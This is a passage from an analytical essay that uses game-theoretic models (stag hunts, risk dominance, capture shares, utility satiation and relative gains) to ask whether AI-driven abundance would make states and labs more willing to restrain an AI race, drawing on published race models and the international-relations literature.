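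Abundance can also undo existing risk dominance. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 200 instead of 100, then without any abundance x is 20, y is 18 and p* is 0.47, so restraint is risk dominant. With w = 0.6, adding an abundance of 100 raises p* to 0.63, and restraint is no longer risk dominant.

The assumption that a lone racer always wins is too strong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible AI agreements between two rival blocs and treats an agreement's stability as depending partly on how much defection raises the defector's chance of winning. If a lone racer wins with probability q, the relevant share is its expected share, q·w + (1 − q)·(1 − w), which is closer to one half than w is. An agreement that lets each side catch up quickly after a breach could therefore help even if winning remained very valuable.

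*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives one way to estimate q. In its illustrative calibration, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, which makes q about 0.71 against a single rival. With d = 0.1, restraint can then become risk dominant as long as the winner's share is below about 0.57, a slightly looser limit than 0.53.

Gan's own model has several labs choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each lab has a stake B that it keeps whoever comes out ahead, as long as there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize Π. With N labs, the prize's share of the total is π = Π/(Π + N·B). Gan measures each lab's reluctance to slow down by a "hurdle", the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. The hurdle is

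N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning.

Who gets the new wealth matters much more than how much of it there is. The size of the prize enters the formula only through π. With three labs and a prize that makes up half of the total, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, and multiplying both Π and B by a thousand does not change it. The hurdle rises to about 14 percent if only the prize grows tenfold, and falls to about 2 percent if only the stakes that labs keep anyway grow tenfold. In the capture model, p* also stays the same if L and D grow in step with A, since all four payoffs then grow by the same factor.

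### Would the winner of an AI race take most of it?

The case for a high w usually starts with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this might happen between nuclear powers. AI might make an adversary's deterrent worthless by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence were behind them, and that others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

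A military lead doesn't determine w, because the winner could use it to hurt the loser in two ways. The winner might dictate the loser's foreign policy but leave it half of an enormous economy. In that case L is large and w is near one half, and abundance dilutes the loss. Or the winner might seize the loser's resources and keep it from getting new ones. In that case w is high, and abundance makes the loss worse. Drexler's argument fits the first case much better than the second.

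Each player chooses based on its own estimate of w, so that estimate matters more than the true value. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way one counts planes or missiles, and that different parties are likely to disagree about how AI shifts the balance of power. A state that expects to lose everything has a high threshold even if its fear is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues similarly note that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

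An economic lead could also give the winner most of the abundance without force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that advanced AI lets a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up, and the larger economy grows faster. Without trade or copying, the leader would eventually produce over 99 percent of the world's output.

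Trade complicates this because the rest of the world can form one large economy. Forethought concludes that a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, much as Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

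*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, simulates two rival economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses that technology, and its hardware. These advantages can fade or reinforce each other. Depending on the settings, 20 to 24 percent of runs were converging toward parity, while 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.

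The hundredfold gap corresponds to a w of about 0.99, but the milder cases may be more informative. In the runs that diverged without reaching that gap, the leader's income was on average about 30 percent above the follower's after 20 years. If the abundance were divided in the same way, w would be 0.57. That exceeds the critical share unless a race carries more than about a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A moderate but lasting lead is therefore enough for Drexler's argument to fail, even if the winner doesn't dominate the world.

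Sytsma's percentages depend heavily on the ranges from which the simulation draws its parameters, and they aren't forecasts. One parameter determines whether a lead in technology reinforces itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The lead is self-reinforcing in five-eighths of that parameter's range, which produces 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap. In the other 4 percent, the leader still becomes dominant without an intelligence explosion, mostly by reinvesting its income in hardware.

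Converting a lead in AI into wealth or power may also be harder than these models suggest. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI first wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

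### Copying and goods that everyone can use

Anything that lets the loser catch up brings w closer to one half. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI with conquered territory, which the conqueror can hold. Rivals may be able to copy, steal or independently discover AI capabilities, so a winner might not keep its monopoly. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Copying helps restraint because a lone racer gains less and a lone restrainer loses less.

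Forethought expects a lot of copying by default. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer, alone made similar systems much easier for others to build. Physical production would spread technology too. American AI firms would have plenty of cognitive labour to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. An American system might instruct workers in a German factory on how to build better robots, which would leave the robots in Germany. If several American firms competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

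Copying may not be enough, for two reasons. First, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a rival's spies wouldn't get faster if the leader began making progress at a hundred times the normal rate. Second, copying a model doesn't copy the economy around it, so a rival can catch up in capability without catching up in economic outcomes. A companion post to the RAND report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which in January 2025 appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

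Copying works best for non-rival goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. A cure for a disease is non-rival once its formula is public. Suppose a world that avoids catastrophe also gives each player non-rival goods worth C, whoever wins the race. This adds C to R, but only (1 − d)·C to the other three payoffs, because a race might destroy the goods. So x rises by d·C and y doesn't change. Non-rival abundance always lowers the threshold in a stag hunt, but slowly if the danger is small. In the earlier case with w = 0.6 and A = 100, p* falls to one half only when C reaches 210, more than four times each player's half of the divisible abundance.

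Gan examines an extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each lab's research also advances the shared frontier and raises the hazard for everyone, and the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Actual releases fall well short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it publishes.

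Much of the expected abundance would come from land, energy and raw materials, which, unlike knowledge, remain rival however advanced the technology. These may be the largest forms of abundance and also the easiest to divide unequally. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to seize the solar system's resources could make its lead permanent. It isn't clear that a leader could take more than its proportional share. But a country with 60 percent of world output that took only 60 percent of the new resources would already have w = 0.6, which is enough in the table to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

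### If the winner would share

In the linear model with d = 0.1, a winner who could keep everything would have to give the loser about 47 percent to bring w below the critical share. A winner might share a great deal in a world of enormous plenty, because it would lose little comfort by doing so. But even if it gave away 30 percent, which would be remarkably generous by historical standards, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma once A passed 77.

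It also matters why the winner gives. A winner who is free to keep everything gives because it prefers to. If it likes being the one who decides who gets what, giving the wealth away may be worth as much to it as keeping it. The rival then has less to fear from restraining alone, which lowers y, but T is as high as before and so is the temptation to race. A commitment made in advance is more useful, because it can take wealth from a winner that would by then rather keep it. (A player who cared about the rival's welfare for its own sake would already value joint restraint more, and would have less reason to race in the first place.)

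GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* proposes such a commitment for companies. AI firms would promise beforehand to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this to an earlier race model in which firms trade safety for speed. Each firm has a level of "enmity" e, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be for it on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next firm. If the firms pledge a share τ of the prize to causes with their own enmity e_wc, the effective enmity is

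e·(1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc).

For example, with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.25. If the firms pledge half of the prize to causes they like fairly well, with e_wc = 0.2, the safety level rises to 0.45. The pledge raises safety by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, as a lower w does in the capture model.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining, especially when the competition is dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. A firm can also make its pledge conditional on every competitor signing, so it doesn't risk being the only one bound. These results are encouraging about whether firms would sign, but they don't show that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall on that scale might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A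 high w therefore makes a pledge more necessary but also harder to enforce, because of the power that comes with it.

No court can force a state to keep such a pledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests soft commitments to share benefits on the grounds that hard ones are probably technically infeasible. A soft commitment lowers y only as far as the rival believes it.

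Sharing can instead begin before anyone wins. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses giving AI resources and technology to states behind the frontier as an incentive to join a treaty. If a state that breaks the treaty loses its access, the benefits add more to R than to T. This could work well for a country with little chance of winning a race. The incentive is weaker for one of two leading powers that expects to take nearly everything, because an equal division gives each of them at most half.

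## Diminishing returns, satiation and rank

A power that expects to win nearly everything is hard to satisfy with half, at least if its utility is linear in resources. Linear utility looks doubtful for players who would be hundreds of times richer than they are now. A country whose people already have almost everything they want might see little reason to risk a catastrophe for more. If so, the capture share w could stop mattering once the expansion is large enough. This is probably the best reply to the capture problem, and it is partly right, but how much it weakens the problem depends mostly on what happens to the loser.

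### The same temptation at every level of abundance

Suppose each player holds 1 unit now and values holdings of c at ln c, the natural logarithm. Present holdings are worth 0, and every doubling adds about 0.69. An N-fold expansion raises the total from 2 to 2N, so an equal split gives each player N.

Leave out catastrophe for the moment, and let a lone racer always win, as before. In a joint race each side wins half the time. The payoffs are

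R = ln N

T = ln(2wN) = ln N + ln(2w)

S = ln N + ln[2(1 − w)]

P = (T + S)/2

The winner's extra utility over an equal split is ln(2w), which doesn't depend on N. For a winner who takes 90 percent, it is 0.59 whether the total grows by half or a millionfold. So x is −0.59 for every N, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma however rich the players become.

Drexler compares this temptation with the whole gain from the expansion, and by that measure it shrinks. At N = 1.5, the expansion is worth 0.41 to each player under an equal split, less than the 0.59 from taking the larger share. At N = 1,000, the expansion is worth 6.91, and the larger share still adds only 0.59. But if nothing can go wrong, a player gets the 6.91 whether it restrains or races. The 6.91 is therefore part of both R and T and cancels in T − R, which leaves racing alone ahead by 0.59.

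The comparison begins to matter when racing puts the 6.91 at risk. Suppose a race fails with probability d, and failure costs the players only the expansion, leaving them with what they have now. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint if

(1 − d)·[ln N + ln(2w)] < ln N,

which requires d > ln(2w)/[ln N + ln(2w)]. With w = 0.9, the risk has to be above 59 percent at N = 1.5, but only above 7.8 percent at N = 1,000. Abundance therefore makes players more cautious about a gamble that could lose it, which is the sound part of Drexler's argument. Restraint becomes risk dominant only at a higher risk, about 20 percent at N = 1,000, because a player also has to consider what happens if it restrains alone.

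### What the loser keeps

Now suppose, for illustration, that a race ends in catastrophe with probability d = 0.1, and that in a catastrophe each player loses the expansion and a further D = 10. On a logarithmic scale, a loss of 10 is as bad as keeping only 1/22,000 of present holdings.

Suppose first that the loser keeps a fixed share of the expanded total, 1 − w. Then R is still ln N, and

T = (1 − d)·[ln N + ln(2w)] − d·D

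S = (1 − d)·[ln N + ln(2(1 − w))] − d·D

P = (T + S)/2

When T is subtracted from R, a fraction d of ln N is left over, because a racer gets the expansion only if there is no catastrophe:

x = d·ln N − (1 − d)·ln(2w) + d·D

P is halfway between T and S, so y is half the gap between them, and ln N cancels:

y = (1 − d)·½·ln[w/(1 − w)]

With w = 0.9, y is 0.99 at every N, while x rises from 0.51 at N = 1.5 to 1.16 at N = 1,000. Abundance now works as Drexler says, increasing the loss from breaking joint restraint without changing the loss from restraining alone.

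Suppose instead that the loser gets none of the expansion and stays at 1 unit, while the winner takes the remaining 2N − 1. The loser's utility without a catastrophe is ln 1, or 0. The payoffs other than R become

T = (1 − d)·ln(2N − 1) − d·D

S = −d·D

P = (T + S)/2

and the two costs are

x = ln N − (1 − d)·ln(2N − 1) + d·D

y = (1 − d)·½·ln(2N − 1)

Here y grows with N too, and faster than x.

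| Expansion, N | p* if the loser keeps a tenth of the total | p* if the loser stays at present holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

If the loser keeps a tenth, p* crosses one half near N = 177 and restraint becomes risk dominant. If the loser stays at present holdings, restraint is risk dominant for a small expansion and stops being so at about N = 2.7. For very large N, x grows like d·ln N and y like ½·(1 − d)·ln N, so p* tends to

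½(1 − d) / [d + ½(1 − d)] = (1 − d)/(1 + d),

which is 0.82 when d is 0.1. That limit falls below one half only if the risk of catastrophe is above one third.

Both columns use the same expansion, utility function and risk. At N = 1,000 the winner gets 1,800 units in one case and 1,999 in the other, and x is about the same (1.16 and 1.07). The loser gets 200 units in one case and 1 in the other, and y rises from 0.99 to 3.42. Diminishing returns weaken greed, as the argument from abundance requires, because they make the last few hundred units nearly worthless to the winner. They don't weaken the fear of being left behind, because they also make the first few hundred units very valuable to whoever doesn't get them.

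Diminishing returns do greatly reduce the share the loser needs for restraint to be risk dominant. With logarithmic utility and N = 1,000, that share is about 7.5 percent, against about 47 percent in the linear model. Any fixed share is enough if the expansion is large enough, but a 5 percent share requires an expansion of about 8,300 times, and a 1 percent share about 20 million times.

### Utility that levels off

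Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so it can't represent the satiable desires that *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* counts in favour of cooperation. If we assume instead that utility levels off, we can set present holdings at 0 and complete satiation at 1, and assume the expansion is large enough that an equal split satiates both players. D is now measured against the gain from present holdings to satiation, so D = 3 means the loss from catastrophe is three times that gain.

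Joint restraint gives R = 1. A lone racer who wins is also sated, so T = (1 − d) − d·D, and

x = 1 − (1 − d) + d·D = d·(1 + D).

The temptation has disappeared. Even a tiny risk of catastrophe makes x positive, because winning brings nothing that an equal split wouldn't have brought.

If the loser is sated too, T, S and P are all equal and y is 0, so p* tends to zero as the expansion grows. A player then needs almost no confidence in its rival. Drexler's argument works best in this case, and it doesn't require an equal division. The loser could have a hundredth of what the winner has, provided that is enough to sate it.

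If the loser gets nothing and stays at 0, then S = −d·D and P = ½(1 − d) − d·D, so y is (1 − d)/2. Restraint is risk dominant only if

d·(1 + D) > (1 − d)/2.

With a 10 percent risk, D must exceed 3.5. Once a half share would satiate each player, further expansion changes neither side of the inequality, so whether it holds depends only on how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely it is.

The loser might also end up worse off than today by an amount L on the same scale, in which case y becomes (1 − d)·(1 + L)/2. If a player thinks defeat is as bad as the catastrophe, then L = D. The factor 1 + D cancels from both sides, and restraint is risk dominant only if d is above one third, however bad the catastrophe is. A government that regards conquest as equivalent to extinction can therefore have a high threshold even if half the world's wealth would sate it.

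### How much risk wealth is worth

What people will pay to avoid dying gives an estimate of how large D is compared with satiation. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should go on developing AI that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. A single planner, with no rivals, maximises everyone's welfare. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. AI in the model raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The planner should keep using it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

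How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with a risk-aversion coefficient γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling.

| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2 percent |

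If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner should stop immediately in all three cases. The logarithmic planner goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Such sensitivity to the annual risk seems a good reason not to rely much on that utility function.

With γ = 2, Jones's figures can be used directly in the bounded race. Utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and death is worth 0. Life today is worth 6 and infinite consumption is worth 7, so reaching satiation adds 1, death costs 6, and D = 6. The race conditions below use Jones's calibration but don't appear in the paper. If the loser stays at present holdings, restraint is risk dominant once d is above 1/15, or about 7 percent, and at d = 0.1 the threshold p* is 0.39. With γ = 3, D is 12 and the required risk is under 4 percent.

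These results are much better for restraint than the logarithmic ones, but they are sensitive to L. At d = 0.1, restraint stops being risk dominant if L is above about 0.56, which with γ = 2 corresponds to a player losing 36 percent of its present holdings. The reassuring figure of 0.39 therefore depends on the winner keeping all the new wealth but taking very little of the old.

Jones's calibration also gives D = 6 for logarithmic utility, instead of the 10 in the example above. In that example, x depends on N and D only through the sum ln N + D, so each unit taken off D requires an expansion 2.7 times larger to keep x the same. With D = 6, if the loser keeps a tenth, restraint becomes risk dominant at about N = 9,700, well beyond Drexler's thousandfold expansion, instead of at 177.

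A ceiling on utility helps in another way if restraint means a full halt and joint restraint brings no abundance. In the LessWrong model of such a race, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a risk of W/(W + D), which a large enough prize W could push arbitrarily close to 1. If utility levels off, W can't exceed 1. With D = 6, the dilemma then ends at a risk of one in seven, even if the winner would have infinite wealth. Jones's cutoff for immediate infinite consumption is half of that, 7.1 percent, because the planner who declines AI still gets ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With γ at 1 or below, the cutoff is 100 percent, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

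Longer life is an exception, since people don't tire of it as they do of consumption. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Jones explains that avoiding death from disease and avoiding extinction are gains "in the same units", so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't apply. The prospect of longer life could work for or against restraint. If rivals who hold back together still get AI's cures, R rises and a catastrophe would destroy more. If holding back means waiting decades for the cures, a leader could be completely satisfied with present wealth and still want to race.

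It is also uncertain whose utility curvature matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar welfare calculation and warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion might decide whether to deploy transformative AI. A risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or less would describe their choice better than one based on the general population. Founders of AI companies have usually taken large risks already, and it would be optimistic to assume that they value safety over further gains as an average household does.

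### Racers who stop once they are rich

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds a rival to Jones's model. It is a student's draft, apparently for a bachelor's thesis, with gaps still marked for completion. Its central result is still worth examining because it seems to confirm that abundance calms a race.

Two teams choose how intensively to use AI. More use raises consumption and the risk of extinction, and the team with the higher total of initial capability and AI use wins. The loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption, where b stands for enmity. The leader uses just enough AI to make the follower give up. With logarithmic utility, this happens when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, reaches

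−ln(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−σΔ)),

where σ is the extinction risk per unit of AI use and Δ is the leader's initial advantage. The numerator is what the follower would gain by winning, and the denominator is the extra risk it would have to take to overtake the leader. As both teams get richer, the same risk costs them more and winning is worth no more than before. At some point the follower prefers a safe second place.

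Currie finds that faster growth reduces racing. The growth rate doesn't appear in the expression above, so the follower gives up at the same level of wealth however fast growth is. Faster growth gets both teams to that level with less AI use and therefore less risk. But that level can be very high. With b = 0.3, σ = 0.01 and Δ = 1.8, the teams keep racing until consumption has grown about a millionfold, when the chance of survival is about 25 percent. A planner would stop after a 55-fold gain, with a 67 percent chance of survival.

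The result also depends on the loser keeping a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption, as in the column of the first table where p* falls. Currie supports a low b by citing Japan, whose income per person was about 77 percent of the American level by 1980. Japan had by then been an American ally for decades, so it may be a poor guide to what a defeated AI power could expect. If b is 0.9 instead, then under the same formula the teams race until the chance of survival is about 1 in 220,000.

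Changing one assumption in Currie's payoffs, so that the loser stays at its present consumption, reverses the conclusion about growth. Greater wealth then never makes anyone stop racing, because the follower's gain from winning grows with the winner's wealth while the extra risk of overtaking stays at 1.8 percent. The follower prefers to race whenever AI raises the winner's consumption by more than about 12 percent.

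Currie also has doubts, and suggests in the draft that rising danger would be more likely than the shrinking value of victory to deter the follower in a real race. Currie finds it hard to imagine China giving up a race because the United States promised enough growth for everyone. In a version where the follower starts out poorer, poverty makes it more willing to gamble, which partly offsets the calming effect of a large lead.

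### Players who want to be ahead

Satiation doesn't help with a player who wants to be ahead of its rival rather than rich. Let victory be worth 1, defeat −1 and equality 0, regardless of how much there is to divide. Then R = 0, T = (1 − d) − d·D, S = −(1 − d) − d·D and P = −d·D, which gives

x = d·D − (1 − d)

y = 1 − d

p* = (1 − d)/(d·D)

N appears nowhere. Multiplying both players' wealth by a thousand leaves them exactly as equal or unequal as before. With a 10 percent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma unless the catastrophe is more than 9 times as bad as victory is good, and restraint is risk dominant only if it is more than 18 times as bad. (If players care about the absolute gap in wealth and not the ratio, abundance makes matters worse, because a given share then produces a larger gap.)

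Drexler recognises that people value status, but thinks vast resources would ease the problem to some degree, because large differences in wealth could coexist with a high standard of living for everyone. That seems right for someone who wants a bigger house than the neighbours, but is less convincing for a state that wants the power to overrule its rival.

Most players presumably care about both wealth and rank. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". It concludes that competing states will reduce work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to the minimum viable level. This conclusion depends heavily on the formula having no term for catastrophe, which the paper omits because it treats defeat as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. Without that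 term, anything that slows a state's own capability lowers its security even when ψ is zero.

The coefficient is still useful in the two-by-two game. If each player subtracts ψ times the rival's payoff from its own, the costs change as follows:

x becomes x − ψ·(R − S)

y becomes y + ψ·(T − P)

In the earlier stag hunt with R = 8, T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, a ψ of 0.2 raises p* from 0.43 to 0.57. Restraint stops being risk dominant once ψ passes 0.11, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once ψ passes 0.5. A larger R still helps as long as ψ is below 1, but each unit adds only 1 − ψ to x. At ψ = 1, R cancels and x becomes S − T, which is negative however large R is.

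With rivalry, capture must also be closer to equal. In the linear model with a 10 percent risk, a ψ of 0.5 lowers the critical share from about 0.528 to 0.509, and a ψ of 1 rules out any share above one half.

Companies may be less rivalrous than states. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but its own capability has the larger effect, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. This gain from shared growth corresponds to a ψ below 1.

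### The dispute over relative gains

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists debated how much relative gains matter to states. Structural realists held that states worry about others gaining more than they do, and so often turn down agreements that would benefit everyone. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states focus mainly on their own gains and can therefore cooperate more often than realists expected.

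Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states and can justify treating their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. The concern matters much less if the underlying game wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. It matters even less when there are more than two competitors, because two states that cooperate can both gain ground on the others, even though they may worry about each other.

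This is only moderately reassuring for AI. A contest among half a dozen companies might resemble Snidal's case of many competitors, but a contest between the United States and China is close to his two-state case, where concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most. In the stag hunt with R = 8, a fairly mild rivalry is enough to make mutual restraint lose its risk dominance, even though the game did not start as a prisoner's dilemma.

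Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, models how changes in the constraints that states face explain when they care about relative gains and when cooperation is feasible. A state that wants only its own prosperity might still watch its rival's gains closely, because the rival could use them against it. On this view, ψ depends on a state's circumstances and isn't a fixed feature of its government's character. It would fall if stable defences made a richer rival less dangerous, which is Drexler's premise about security, and it would rise if AI made attack easier.

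Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected to both models. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he argues that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model is constructive but ignores other important reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal responds with a further proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputes. Powell discusses the merits of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. The exchange leaves the two-state case largely intact, since Snidal's defence concerns larger numbers of states.

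*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a later blog post for students, rejects the terms of the dispute and argues that when states divide something, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other, and any benefits that follow are a separate dividend. For example, in 1993 India and China reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after 1962, and India settled for less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The division of an AI windfall has the same structure. Growth increases the dividend, but for any given total, a larger w for one side leaves a smaller share for the other. The post also points out that a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other, because there may be no next round in which to retaliate.

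Wealth and rank are also harder to separate than they are in the algebra. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993), two states must keep dividing their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake. Powell shows that under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which neither attacks, so this trade-off needn't lead to war. But the trade-off limits the effect of satiation, because people may eventually want no more consumption, whereas the arms a state needs depend on what its rival has. If the winner of a race ends up nine times as rich as the loser and both spend the same fraction on weapons, the winner has nine times the weapons at N = 1.5 and at N = 1,000. So the loser may be 200 times richer than it is today and still be no better able to defend itself against the winner.

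## What published models of AI races imply when the prize grows

The examples so far use simple payoffs that isolate one assumption at a time. Published models of AI races add detail about speed, safety and the odds of winning. Few were designed to study abundance, but each includes a prize, and changing the size of that prize shows what abundance would do under the model's assumptions.

The effect of a larger prize depends largely on what the players lose in a disaster. In some models they lose a fixed amount, which a large enough prize can outweigh. In others they lose only the prize, so the loss grows with it.

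### When a catastrophe has a fixed cost

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The payoffs for a mutual pause still include a winner, who reaches superintelligence safely, so the pause is temporary. Joint restraint therefore delivers the abundance, as Drexler's argument requires.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W. Here W is the winner's advantage (not the prize W of the LessWrong model) and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15 if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and with probability 0 if it paused.

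Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. How much depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, a state that races alone against an equal rival wins 82 percent of the time. For two equal states and W = 1, the payoffs are

R = 0.5

T = 0.82·(0.85 − 0.15·C)

S = 0.18 − 0.82·0.15·C

P = 0.425 − 0.15·C

and, before rounding, the two costs come to about

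x = 0.123·C − 0.195

y = 0.243 − 0.027·C.

A state's loss from breaking joint restraint, x, is positive when C is above about 1.6, and its loss from restraining alone, y, is positive when C is below about 8.9. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, which the preprint calls the world of Trust. Below about 1.6 both states race, and above about 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

The preprint gives formulas for these two boundaries but doesn't cover risk dominance. A mutual pause is risk dominant when x exceeds y, which requires C to be above about 2.9. When C is between 1.6 and 2.9, a mutual pause is an equilibrium, but racing is risk dominant.

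C is the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of the prize, so if the prize doubles and the harm stays the same, C halves. The table starts from C = 4 and keeps doubling the prize.

| Prize | C | p* with W = 1 | p* with W = 0.7 | p* with W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.12 | none (restraint always better) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.42 | none (restraint always better) |
| 4 | 1 | none (racing always better) | 0.85 | none (restraint always better) |
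| 8 | 0.5 | none (racing always better) | none (racing always better) | 0.10 |

With W = 1, doubling the prize once means restraint is clearly no longer risk dominant, and doubling it again leaves racing as the only equilibrium. This happens even though joint restraint also delivers the larger prize. A state that pauses with its rival expects half of the prize, while a lone racer expects 0.82 × 0.85, or about 70 percent. Each addition to the prize therefore raises the lone racer's payoff (T) by more than the payoff from joint restraint (R).

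A smaller winner's advantage, W, makes it much easier for restraint to be risk dominant. With W = 0.7, C must exceed 1.7 instead of 2.9. In general, C must exceed about 3.92·W − 1, which it does for any prize if W is below about 0.26, meaning the loser gets at least 74 percent of what the winner gets. This limit is like the critical capture share, but slightly looser because a lone racer can lose.

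Greater uncertainty also favors restraint. If σ doubles to 0.2, a lone racer wins only 68 percent of the time, and with W = 1 the C needed for risk dominance falls from 2.9 to 1.2. The preprint likewise reports that, in the equilibria, certainty about how to build superintelligence encourages racing.

A larger prize can also end mutual restraint between unequal states. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. At C = 4, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause. If the prize doubles, the frontrunner still pauses but the laggard races, which the preprint calls Subversion. If the prize doubles again, both race. The laggard starts racing first because it expects so little from a joint pause.

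The preprint ends hopefully, arguing that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging. It cites open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence concerns how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms, but C is a ratio that also depends on the value of the prize. States and companies may have been raising their estimates of the prize over the same years. The preprint mentions that the chief executive of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If both estimates have risen by the same proportion, C hasn't changed.

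### When players assume that the rival will deploy

In that model, a catastrophe of fixed size deters racing as long as the prize isn't too large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that such a catastrophe doesn't deter players at all once a race is under way.

In Tan's model, whichever of two players deploys AGI first pays an investment cost I and becomes the leader. If the system is safe, the leader gets a share w of its value V and the follower gets the rest. If not, both lose D. With d as the probability of catastrophe, the payoffs from leading and following are

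Lead = (1 − d)·w·V − d·D − I

Follow = (1 − d)·(1 − w)·V − d·D.

The term d·D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

V > I / [(1 − d)·(2w − 1)],

however bad a catastrophe would be. But leading has a positive expected value only when

V > (I + d·D) / [(1 − d)·w].

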